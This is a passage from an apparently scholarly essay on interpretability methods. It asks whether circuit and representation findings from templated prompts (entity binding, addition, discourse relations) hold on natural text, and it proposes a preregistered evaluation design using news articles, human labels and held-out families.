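Models also have to track which things in a text belong together, an ability called entity binding. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) gives a typical test. The prompt places the medicine in box D and the rose in box C, then ends with "Box D contains the". The model can answer only by connecting box D with the medicine.

Early research on short lists found strong evidence that models do this by position. The model identifies that box D was in the first statement, then retrieves the object from that statement. Zhou's vectors, which made a model answer with the second fact in a list of four, fit this account well.

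*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh et al., 2025) tested longer lists and found that the positional mechanism becomes unreliable in the middle of the list. Models also use two other mechanisms. Given "Ann loves pie" and the question "Who loves pie?", a model can find Ann through the word "pie", which is bound to her, or through a direct pointer to "Ann". All three mechanisms normally give the same answer, so telling them apart requires interventions under which they would give different answers.

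The pattern was consistent across nine models and ten binding tasks. A causal model that combines the three mechanisms agreed with the language models' predictions 95% of the time. It still worked when Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested it on much longer inputs, with open-ended text between the groups of entities. These results limit the positional account to short lists and the ends of longer ones. The longer inputs were only partly natural, however, because the researchers inserted the entity groups themselves. An ordinary story might say in one chapter that Ann loves pie and refer to her only as "she" in the next.

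### Addition with more digits

Even changing nothing but the numbers can change the circuit. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, divided addition problems of the form "a + b =" into 64 subtasks, in which each number has between one and eight digits. For each subtask, he measured the importance of every connection *e* in Gemma-2-2B, a model with over 79,000 of them, as

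*c(e) = E[L(M without e) − L(M)]*

where *M* is the model, *L* is a measure of its performance and *E* is the average over problems in the subtask. Two subtasks have similar circuits if they rank the connections in a similar order. A model is stable on a task if the average rank correlation between its subtasks stays above a chosen threshold, however one divides the task among the divisions under consideration.

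With a threshold of 0.6 for treating two circuits as equivalent, the subtasks fell into about five groups: problems whose numbers are equally long, those whose numbers differ in length by one digit, those with a longer first number, those with a longer second number, and those with a single-digit second number. At 0.4 there was only one group, so the circuits have a good deal in common, and the number of groups depends on the threshold. However, a separate map of the circuits that does not use the threshold showed the same five groups.

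The model also performed differently on these groups. Swapping the two numbers doesn't change their sum, but in some cases it changed the model's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. Sun infers that the model has not fully learned that the order doesn't matter. This seems right as a description of its behaviour. It is less certain that the unstable circuit causes the errors, and Sun treats this only as a possibility. The ranking of connections may partly reflect the errors themselves, because connections can have different effects on problems that the model gets wrong.

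This narrows any claim about "the addition circuit" based on, say, two-digit numbers. The relation, template and operation are the same here, so even testing on held-out numbers of the same lengths would not reveal the problem.

### Causation and antithesis

In *For What Reason?*, Bhattacharyya and Wein (July 2026) investigated how LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B represent two discourse relations, which are links in meaning between parts of a text. Their task might seem to avoid the artificiality of the lists, names and sums above. In "John studied hard, so he was able to pass the exam", the first part causes the second. In "John studied hard, yet he was unable to pass the exam", the second part contrasts with the expectation set up by the first, a relation called antithesis. The model sees the sentence with a blank in place of "able" or "unable" and must choose between the two words.

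These sentences read more naturally than statements about medicine in boxes, but they don't come from natural text. Bhattacharyya and Wein wrote a few pairs by hand and had ChatGPT produce more on the same pattern. They trained probes on 130 samples and tested them on another 30, which they checked themselves. Both sentences in a pair must have the same number of words. As in the Polar Probe's more naturalistic test, the wording varies, but a language model wrote sentences to fit the hypothesis.

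The design prevents some shortcuts because a model must combine the linking word with the meaning of the first clause. For example, "so" goes with "able" after "studied hard" but with "unable" after "breaks rules", and adding "not" reverses the answer. Without examples in the prompt, LLaMA had an F1 score of 0.96 and Mistral 0.80.

However, every causal sentence contains "so" and every antithesis contains "yet", which means a representation of causation would look just like a representation of the word "so". In one experiment, the researchers copied activations at the linking word between two sentences that differ only in that word. Doing this in an early layer is almost the same as replacing "so" with "yet", and should change the answer whether or not the model represents discourse relations. Copying at this position stops working in later layers, while copying at the end of the prompt starts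 to work in the middle layers. This result is more informative because it suggests by which layer the model has used the word, but it still doesn't show whether the model treats "so" as one of several signs of a cause. Testing sentences with "therefore", "because" and "although", or with no linking word, would help to answer that.

Circuits also varied with the prompt. Bhattacharyya and Wein compared the 1,000 most important connections with and without worked examples in the prompt and found that 51% were the same. For negative verbs, such as "breaks" in "breaks rules", the overlap was 33.9%. They take the 51% as a sign of a stable core, which is reasonable, since two random selections from such a large model would share almost nothing. But adding a few examples to the prompt still replaced about half of the top 1,000 connections.

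Even with natural wording, the finding would rest on only two relations. If both were drawn at random and the finding held for both, the calculation for families in which every test succeeds would still allow it to fail for up to 78% of other relations. Cause and contrast are also an unusually clear pair of opposites. Replacing the 30 test sentences with sentences from newspapers would show whether the finding holds in other people's prose, but not how models represent examples, conditions or summaries. Bhattacharyya and Wein suggest that their methods could extend to other relations. Testing those would probably teach us more than using more natural sentences for these two.

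### Findings that held, narrowed or failed

| Finding | Wider test | Type of text | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The indirect object heads | Answer repeated two or three times | Templates | Held |
| The three-step indirect object algorithm | The same | Templates | Narrowed to prompts that repeat one name |
| One indirect object circuit in GPT-2 | A separate circuit for each prompt | Templates | Narrowed: same name-mover head, different signals |
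| A head that works against the right name | Web text | Natural | Narrowed: copy suppression explains 76.9% of its effect |
| A BERT neuron with one simple meaning | Several datasets | Natural | Overturned |
| Simplified attention in bracket and code models | New structures and programming languages | Generated strings and real code | Narrowed |
| Binding by position | Longer lists | Mostly templates | Narrowed, with two further mechanisms |
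| One addition circuit | Numbers of different lengths | One template | Narrowed, with some shared components |

The study of causation and antithesis isn't in the table because nobody took an existing finding to wider material in it.

Claims about which components matter held up better than claims about what those components do. The same heads kept turning up in the indirect object experiments, but the description of what they did changed. This makes sense because a large component can take part in several computations, and a short description can easily leave some out. Claims about which components matter are also easier to satisfy, because "these heads matter" rules out much less than "these heads remove repeated names".

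The table doesn't give a reliable success rate. Researchers choose which findings to re-examine, perhaps picking ones they already doubt, and a surprising failure is easier to publish than a confirmation. Only one of the eight findings failed outright, but most of the tests stayed close to the original task, and the number of cases falls as the text becomes more natural.

### Olah's case against narrow distributions

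Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who works on interpretability, discussed with researchers on the AI Alignment Forum whether it is worth studying a real model on a narrow set of prompts. His main concern was safety. He wants to know how a model will behave in situations unlike those already tested, so he considers an explanation that works on a narrow set of inputs and fails elsewhere more dangerous than a general explanation with gaps.

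Olah had a specific reason to expect such failures. Language models seem to store more features than they have dimensions, so features and circuits overlap. On a narrow set of prompts, most of them stay inactive, so a component may appear to have one clear function. Broader text activates other features in the same component, and its function no longer looks so clear. In Anthropic's early days, Olah studied arithmetic in language models using only arithmetic expressions, and he soon found partial explanations. When he returned to the full range of training text, he saw that the components were also doing other things, often as their main function. He described this as a very casual investigation, so it is only weak evidence of how common the problem is.

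Olah compared two ways of describing proteins that compete to bind to a target. One records how strongly each protein binds, and the other lists which proteins block which others under normal conditions. The list is simpler and is accurate under those conditions, but only the binding strengths would predict what happens in an unusual mixture. In his view, a researcher can always derive the narrow account from the general one by adding information about which inputs occur, but not the reverse.

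A researcher at Redwood Research asked Olah whether studying a real model on a narrow task was any better than training a small model on that task and interpreting it. Olah said he might prefer the small model, because it has plenty of spare capacity for its one task. Overlapping features are therefore less likely to interfere, and an explanation of the model is more likely to be true. He accepted that it is then unclear what the small model can teach us about a large one.

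In reply, the Redwood researcher mostly agreed that the advantage of narrow work over studying small models was unclear, and gave the indirect object task as an example. After skimming tens of thousands of passages of web text, they thought that sentences of exactly that form were far from central to what the model does. But they defended narrow work for cases where a real model behaves strangely on a narrow set of inputs. They argued that researchers should be able to explain such behaviour, and that a small model trained from scratch may not show it at all. They added that the explanation would probably have to refer to how the model behaves on broader text.

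The post that started the discussion gave a different reason for paying attention to particular inputs, that a model's weights may make no sense without them. For example, a head might suggest related nouns in news articles but switch off in Python code by attending to Python keywords. Someone who read its weights without knowing that these keywords rarely occur in news articles would misunderstand it. Olah agreed that researchers should use data, just as programmers learn about an unfamiliar program by watching it run. Data can also help separate what a model has usefully learned from accidental quirks. But he objected to explanations that stay tied to a narrow set of inputs.

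A commenter also challenged Olah with his own group's work on induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict whatever followed it. These heads do other things too, so the commenter asked whether "induction head" was also a description based on particular inputs, while conceding that induction occurs in far more text than the indirect object pattern does. Olah answered that induction still seemed to be these heads' main function, judging from an informal look at many random passages. He also distinguished a poor description of a component from a component with several functions. If a neuron that seemed to detect golden retrievers turns out to detect floppy ears, the researcher's theory was wrong, but the neuron still has one function.

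The BERT neurons are a good example of what Olah feared. The indirect object heads are harder to classify. Follow-up experiments found the same heads again, but mostly on sentences about two people and a gift, which can't show what else the heads do. Copy suppression shows that a head's wider role can be very different from what the task suggests. Small models are a doubtful substitute for larger ones here. A one-layer network with two attention heads can learn a symbolic version of the indirect object task perfectly, whereas the circuit in GPT-2 Small has 26 heads. An explanation of the small network could be completely correct and still miss most of what GPT-2 does with the same kind of sentence.

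## What a naturalistic evaluation must show

Olah wants explanations that hold across the full range of text. Testing on natural text doesn't guarantee this. For the BERT neurons, each collection of natural sentences suggested a convincing meaning, but a different one. To show that a model uses a representation when it processes ordinary text, researchers have to do more than find sentences that nobody wrote for the experiment:

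1. They say which texts, relations and models the claim covers, and sample from those.
2. They label the hidden concept without help from the method they are testing.
3. Their readout finds the concept in passages that imply it without stating it, and beats matched baselines there.
4. Their intervention changes the behaviour that the hypothesis predicts and spares comparable behaviour.
5. The result holds for relation families that they kept out of the method's development.
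6. They report how much of the model's behaviour on natural text the representation explains.
7. They fix their predictions before looking at the test data.

Weaker claims must meet fewer of these requirements. Someone who claims only that a concept is decodable from news articles can omit the intervention, and an existence claim doesn't need held-out families.

### The population a claim covers

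The description "natural text" is too vague to sample from. Wikipedia, court judgments and chat logs are all natural, and a model may handle them differently. A usable description would be "English news articles from 2026, at points where the next word depends on something the article has implied but not named". Researchers would then know what to collect, and readers would know which text the result doesn't cover.

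Joshi and colleagues want every interpretability claim to specify an estimand, the exact quantity that would answer the question. Here it could be the share of cases in which replacing something the text implies changes the model's next word to the one that fits the replacement. The claim "the model represents countries" doesn't include a quantity, so it is hard to say what result would count against it. They also want researchers to state which interventions they mean and which explanations can't be distinguished using their evidence.

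Causal inference has a theory of transportability, which sets out when an effect measured in one population carries over to another. Joshi and colleagues hope to apply it to interpretability, but they list as an open question whether researchers can use it to predict in advance which prompts an edit will affect. Their framework is a good guide to what a claim should include, but researchers still have to test the claim on new text, and the framework doesn't specify how many families to sample.

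The population includes models as well. Trott asks what we can infer about other models from a finding in one, and proposes five respects in which a mechanism could carry over: what it does, when it develops in training, where it sits in the network, how it interacts with other components, and what geometric form it takes. In his own study, attention to the preceding token emerged after about 1,000 training steps in all four sizes of model, but its position in the network varied much more. A claim that the same mechanism exists in other models can therefore be true in one respect and false in another.

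Trott mentions prompts only in a footnote, as another source of variation that would complicate the choice of population. Prompts mattered little for his question, since his results were very consistent across the ten stories he used. But he was studying attention to the previous token, which hardly depends on what a text is about. The evidence for unstated concepts has varied greatly with the relation and the task.

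### Labels for something the text leaves out

Suppose an article contains the words "She landed at Narita late on Tuesday, and after paying the taxi driver she had only a few hundred", followed by "yen". The unstated intermediate between "Narita" and "yen" is Japan. Somebody has to work that out for an article, whereas for a template it is already available from the program that filled the slots.

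If researchers select passages where their lens shows "Japan", the lens can't fail the test. Asking a language model to check the lens's output is only a little better. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) warns that a model shown the same evidence may approve a plausible concept name that no person would have come up with independently. Joshi and colleagues cite work in which automatic scores for such descriptions were high even for random structure. It is safer to have people who haven't seen any readout read the passage up to the missing word and write down what it implies.

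People make mistakes too, and these weaken the result by a predictable amount. Suppose half the passages imply the concept and half don't, and annotators label a share *q* of each kind correctly. Let the readout average *μ₁* on passages that really imply the concept and *μ₀* on the others. The group labelled "implied" then averages *qμ₁ + (1 − q)μ₀*, and the other group averages *qμ₀ + (1 − q)μ₁*. The measured difference is

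*(2q − 1)(μ₁ − μ₀)*

If labels are correct 85% of the time, the measured difference shrinks to 70% of its true size, and researchers need about twice as many passages (1/0.7²) to detect it as reliably as they would with perfect labels. A perfect readout would score 85% against these labels, and one that is right 90% of the time would score 78%.

Labelling errors do less damage when the classes are balanced. If only 5% of passages imply the concept and annotators label 85% of each kind correctly, about three quarters of the passages labelled "implied" will be mistakes, and the measured difference between the two groups will shrink to 22% of its true size. Most concepts are rare in ordinary text, so a random sample would need extremely accurate labels.

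Using two annotators and keeping only the labels they agree on reduces errors. If each is right 85% of the time and they err independently, they agree on about 75% of passages in a balanced set, and 97% of the agreed labels are correct. But dropping the disagreements also drops the ambiguous passages, so the finding covers only clear ones. Annotators may also share a bias. If they write "Japan" whenever they see a Japanese surname, and the readout also responds to surnames, their errors will make the readout look better than it is.

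A null result on natural text could mean that the model doesn't use the concept, that the labels are too poor, or that the intervention is too weak in a long passage. Researchers can separate these possibilities with a positive control, a known effect measured with the same tools under the same conditions. For example, they could take a two-hop question on which the swap already works, insert it into the same articles, and check that the swap still works. They could also flip 15% of the labels in a synthetic task where they are all correct, and check that the effect remains visible.

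If the control fails, the main test has no result. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules models keep during training, records a prediction as unscoreable, rather than as a pass or a failure, when a check on the instrument or the intervention fails.

### Text written by a language model

Researchers could avoid much of the labelling by asking a language model to write passages that imply Japan without naming it. The wording would vary more than a template's, and each passage would already have a label. But the results may then depend on the model that wrote the passages.

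*Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations* (Naseh and Mireshghallah, 2025) found a clear case of this in tests of whether a text was in a model's training data. The simplest test assumes that a model predicts its training texts more accurately than other texts. The usual score is the AUC, which here is the probability that the model predicts a random training text more accurately than a random text from outside the training set, so guessing gives 0.5.

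Naseh and Mireshghallah ran their tests on GPT-Neo 2.7B. When the training text and the outside text were both human-written Wikipedia text, the simplest test had an AUC of 0.66. They then kept the first 30 tokens of each outside text and had a language model write the rest. The AUC fell to 0.20 with Llama 3.1 and 0.39 with GPT-3.5, which means the test now tended to rank machine-written text as more familiar than text GPT-Neo had trained on. This makes sense because language models tend to write text that other language models assign high probability. Naseh and Mireshghallah conclude that the tests were detecting machine-written text.

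Some results were less extreme. The same test scored 0.61 on scientific papers when GPT-3.5 was the writer, below its score on human text but above chance. Naseh and Mireshghallah single out the test that adjusts for how well a text compresses as robust to the problem, because it usually stayed above 0.5. However, its AUC on Wikipedia rose from about 0.62 with human text to 0.96 when Llama 2 was the writer. Replacing the non-member texts shouldn't improve a membership test that much, so this test was probably detecting the change of author too.

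They warn that other evaluations based on a model's loss (its prediction error) could have the same flaw. For interpretability, the worst design would compare model-written passages that imply a concept with human-written passages that don't, since a probe could succeed just by recognising which passages a model wrote. Having one model write both sets removes that difference but doesn't make the passages representative. A model asked to suggest Japan may well use the most typical clues, which would make the concept easier to infer than it is in a newspaper. Model-written passages are useful for developing a method, but the final test should use text written by people.

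### Readouts and interventions without minimal pairs

Clues in natural text often occur together. An article that implies Japan may also contain Japanese names, Japanese cities and the word "yen". If a readout produces "Japan", it may reflect only these words, not an inference the model drew from them. Researchers therefore need a baseline that sees the same words, such as a classifier that uses only word counts. They can also match each passage with one on a similar topic that implies a different country, so that a readout can't succeed by recognising the topic. Passages that name the country are unsuitable because the model may have just retained the name. Collecting more passages with the same clues doesn't help either, just as more swaps of the same kind would not have helped in the task with sixteen prompts.

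Natural examples of a concept also vary more than synthetic ones. *Linking normative models of natural tasks to descriptive models of neural response* points out that natural images showing the same speed or depth vary much more than the artificial patterns used in laboratories. Researchers therefore need more natural examples to reach the same precision.

Natural text contains no minimal pairs, because two real articles never differ only in the country. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by keeping the article fixed and changing the activation. If they replace Japan with Mexico in the activation, "yen" should become "pesos", but predictions that don't depend on the country should stay the same throughout the passage. Without that comparison, a swap might appear to work because it pushes the whole text towards Mexico. Joshi and colleagues likewise regard a direction that steers a model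 as a means of control. They ask for evidence that it is specific and transfers to other data before anyone calls it a variable that the model computes with.

Some of the best predictions are that something will not change. For example, in an article set in France, replacing France with Germany should change "Paris" to "Berlin" but leave "euros" unchanged.

If the model saw the article during training, it may also produce "yen" from memory without identifying any country. Researchers can't easily screen for this, because tests for whether a text was in the training data barely beat guessing on open models in studies cited by Naseh and Mireshghallah. Using articles published after the model's training data ends is more reliable, although a new article may still quote an old one.

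An intervention that always works may still matter at only one word in a thousand, so researchers should report what share of behaviour on natural text the mechanism explains, as the study of copy suppression did for one attention head. They also need to test on held-out families of text, because a mechanism may matter a great deal in articles about countries and be absent from those about diseases.

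### Predicting behaviour on unseen data

A demanding test of an explanation is whether it predicts what the model will do on inputs that nobody has tried. Sharkey and colleagues list such prediction among the open problems of interpretability and consider it difficult, and arguably impossible, without understanding the model's internals.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Two rules fitted the training data equally well. One rule accepts a string if it has as many closing as opening brackets, and the other also requires the brackets to nest properly. All the models did almost perfectly on familiar strings, but they split into groups on strings such as ")(", where the rules disagree.

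The researchers looked at attention only on familiar strings. In some models, certain heads distinguished positions where more brackets had closed than opened. These models usually followed the nesting rule on the new strings, so the attention pattern predicted behaviour that the researchers hadn't yet observed.

To remove the pattern, Li and colleagues then made every head attend equally to all earlier positions. For models with one type of head, accuracy under the nesting rule fell on the new strings, as expected if the heads implement the rule. For models with another type, it rose, so those heads had been lowering accuracy under the rule they predicted. On familiar strings, the same change lowered accuracy by only 0.6% on average, and the effects on familiar and new strings correlated at only 0.24. They infer that finding no effect from removing a mechanism is weak evidence that the model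 doesn't use it, perhaps because backup mechanisms take over on familiar data.

A study by Huang, Tao and colleagues, *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025), published two months earlier, seems to favour causal evidence. They predicted whether a language model's answer was correct on five tasks, including the indirect object task and multiple-choice questions. To shift the inputs, they changed either something irrelevant, such as a dollar sign to a lira sign in a question about prices, or the inputs themselves, such as the language of the names.

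The paper's best method runs the model on the new input, takes the activation that carries the intermediate variable, and inserts it into runs on other inputs. If the model then gives the same answer it gave to the new input, the method predicts that the answer is right. On shifted inputs, this raised average AUC by 13.84% over earlier methods, which use the model's confidence or activations chosen without causal evidence.

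The two studies differ in ways that make their results easier to reconcile. Li and colleagues predicted which rule a whole model follows, using a population of models that followed different rules. Huang and colleagues predicted single answers, and they located the variable with interventions that had to produce specific new answers. That is a much stricter test than flattening all the attention and measuring how much performance suffers. Together, the results suggest that prediction and intervention support different claims. A pattern that predicts behaviour may be enough for a monitor even if the model doesn't use it, but showing that the model uses it still requires an intervention. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that their method relies on synthetic tasks with known rules and hundreds of trained models, conditions that may not hold for real-world models.

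*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes a competition on more realistic material. Entrants receive an olympiad mathematics problem that a model has solved and must predict, preferably from the model's internals, whether the model will also solve altered versions. In the organisers' first trials, where guessing would be right 50% of the time, a probe on the model's activations was right 58% of the time (±7.5), compared with 69% (±10) for a simple classifier based on the model's confidence.

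The private test set will contain 30 problems, each tried on at least eight models, for about 240 cases. The organisers treat 240 as the effective sample size. But different models' results on the same problem will probably be correlated, so the number of problems matters more than the number of cases for a claim about new problems.

Another way to test an explanation is to give it to a language model and ask for predictions. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that the predicting model can make its predictions without using the explanation. A fair test would compare its predictions with and without the explanation.

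These predictions are worth little if researchers choose them after seeing the data. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in mathematics, the researchers recorded the data split, the layers, six predictions and a numerical pass mark for each prediction for every model before they computed any result on the held-out data. They then reported every outcome, including the misses. In *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), a study of merged models, 7 of 14 such predictions held, 4 failed and 3 had mixed results. Reporting only the seven would have made the theory look more successful than it was.

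*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that being able to repeat an experiment in thirty seconds is a reason to preregister it, because researchers can more easily keep trying until something works. Interventions on activations are just as easy to repeat. Researchers can still explore freely, as long as they label it as exploration.

Some researchers would drop several of the requirements. Joshi and colleagues attribute to Nanda and others the pragmatic view that interpretability should aim for success on well-chosen practical tasks instead of true accounts of the mechanism. Joshi and colleagues reply that we can infer little about other material from success on such a task unless the evidence rules out explanations that would work on the task and fail elsewhere. They are right about general claims. But a developer who wants a monitor for one kind of document, and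 tests it on a fair sample of those documents, needs the causal account much less until the documents change.

### Artificial and natural stimuli in neuroscience

Neuroscientists who study vision have long argued about the same choice between synthetic and natural stimuli. They disagreed about how to reach their goal, but there was some agreement on the goal itself. Carandini, Demb and colleagues (2005) write in *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?* that we can claim to know what the system does once we can predict its responses to arbitrary stimuli, including natural ones.

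*In praise of artifice* (Rust and Movshon, 2005) argues for building models with artificial stimuli, such as bars and gratings, and using natural images only to test them. It concerns the primary visual cortex, where older models treated a neuron as a filter that responds to images resembling that filter. The paper lists five important things that these models missed, including adaptation to contrast and suppression by surrounding parts of the image. Researchers discovered all five with artificial stimuli. It is hard to tell why a neuron responds to a natural image, because the features of such images occur together. And if a model fails on natural images, researchers must go back to artificial ones to find out what is missing. Rust and Movshon make an exception for exploring brain areas about which little is known.

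Felsen and Dan (2005) argued for natural stimuli in *A natural approach to studying vision*, published in the same issue of the journal. They noted that most ideas about sensory processing came from work with simple stimuli, and that a growing number of researchers doubted that these alone were enough.

Nastase, Goldstein and Hasson (2020), in *Keep it real*, go further and want research to start from natural material. They write that models built in controlled experiments often explained little of what happened outside them. The hypotheses themselves may be the problem. For example, a laboratory task can separate holding information in memory from processing it, but that distinction may not hold in reading, where a reader combines each new word with everything before it. They also draw on the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who made a complaint similar to Clark's and wanted researchers to sample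 situations as well as people. Nastase and colleagues accept that natural material brings correlated variables and less statistical power for rare phenomena, and they still use controlled experiments to test hypotheses.

The two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Both would judge a model by how it does on natural material, but they disagree about where hypotheses should come from. Rust and Movshon's strongest argument is somewhat weaker for language models, because researchers can change an internal variable exactly without altering the article the model is reading. Researchers still have to know what the variable represents, and the correlated clues in natural text make that as hard as Rust and Movshon say.

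Nastase and colleagues' argument about hypotheses is persuasive. For example, the account of entity binding by position came from short lists, and longer lists revealed two further mechanisms. But large collections of natural material can also mislead. *In Praise of Artifice Reloaded* reports that models fitted to databases of natural images misrepresented basic visual phenomena that simple artificial patterns revealed.

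### From template to article in steps

If a finding holds for a template and fails in newspapers, the failure alone doesn't show why. Changing one thing at a time does. *How context changes the neural basis of perception and language* makes a similar point about experiments on people, where researchers can add or vary context without giving up control. For the example about Japan, the steps could look like this:

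| Material | What changes from the row above |
|---|---|
| "The currency of the country with Narita airport is the" | (starting point) |
| The same question in fifty people's own words | Wording |
| Those questions, each after an unrelated paragraph from a newspaper | Surrounding text |
| A question about the currency after a real passage that implies the country | Source of the clue |
| The real passage alone, up to "a few hundred" | Task: continuing the text instead of answering |
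| Random points in the same newspapers | Choice of where to look |

The countries and the relation stay the same until the last row. If a swap works 80% of the time in the first three rows and 30% in the fourth, the difficulty is in drawing the inference from real prose. If the drop comes in the fifth row, the model uses the representation to answer questions but not to continue a text. The Claude study found such a pattern for the language of a passage.

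The steps all concern one relation, so researchers have to repeat them for other families. Nastase and colleagues would also object that variables interact. Long context and indirect clues might each be harmless alone but cause a failure together, so researchers still need the test on real articles even when each step looks safe on its own.

### A design for unstated intermediate concepts

One example is the claim that a particular open model, when continuing English news text, identifies things the article implies but hasn't named and uses them to predict later words. The numbers below are one reasonable choice, not a standard.

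The researchers collect articles published after the model's training data ends, from several dozen outlets so that no single source dominates. They draw one sample of 5,000 random points, each in a different article, to measure how often unstated concepts matter. Most of these points will be useless for testing swaps, so a second sample targets articles that first name something late in the text, such as one that mentions Japan only in its sixth paragraph. The passage ends before that mention, and the rest of the article provides a label that doesn't depend on the lens.

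The random sample also shows which kinds of thing newspapers leave unstated, such as countries, diseases, sports and companies. From the kinds with enough passages, the researchers draw 26 at random and treat each as a family. They use six to develop the method and keep the other 20 for the test. With two relations per family and 15 passages per relation, the test has 600 passages. Given the variation assumed earlier between families, relations and items, the standard error is about 6 points, and the 95% interval extends 13 points either side of the average. If all 20 families succeeded, the failure rate among other such families could still be as high as 14%.

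Three annotators read each passage up to the cut and write down what it implies. The researchers keep a passage if at least two annotators give the name that appears later in the article, and they report how many passages they discard. They also search each passage for the name and related words, such as "Japanese". The annotators then mark a point in the same passage where the next word doesn't depend on the hidden concept.

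In the readout test, the lens has to pick the right name from ten of the same kind, so chance is 10%, and it has to beat a classifier based on word counts. The intervention test replaces the concept with another of its kind that calls for a different next word, and succeeds if that word becomes more likely than the original word. The researchers compare this replacement with a random change of the same size. They also swap the answer directly and check that swapping the intermediate concept takes effect in earlier layers. Comparison with the direct answer swap changed the interpretation of the results in Nanda's replication on Qwen.

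The positive control is a set of two-hop questions inserted into the same articles, and the swap must work on at least half of them. The researchers choose the layers and the strength of the swap using the six development families, then publish these settings and the following interpretations before they examine the other 20 families. "Net success" means the success rate of the swap minus that of the random change.

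| Result on the 20 held-out families | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Average net success above 40%, with the whole interval above 25%; the marked points stay the same; the intermediate swap takes effect before the answer swap | Confirms the claim for news text |
| High success in some families and almost none in others | Narrows the claim to certain families, which need a new test on new passages |
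| The readout beats its baselines but the swap fails | Narrows the claim to decodability |
| The swap changes the marked points as much as the target words | No support, since the intervention isn't specific |
| The whole interval for net success below 10%, and the positive control passes | Refutes the general claim, though the model may still do this occasionally |
| The positive control fails | No result |

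Results between these cases leave the claim unresolved. Wrong labels would lower the success rate, because a swap that starts from the wrong concept will rarely produce the predicted word. If the true rate were 60% and 85% of the labels were right, the measured rate would be about 51%. This is a good reason to report label accuracy next to the result.

The random sample can also be used to estimate how often the representation decides the next word in news text. Suppose 100 of the 5,000 points depend on an unstated concept and the swap works at 45 of them. The representation would then decide the next word at 0.9% of points. Many words, such as "of" and "the", need no such inference, so a small figure wouldn't make the mechanism unimportant. But for monitoring, the swap's failure at the other 55 points matters just as much.
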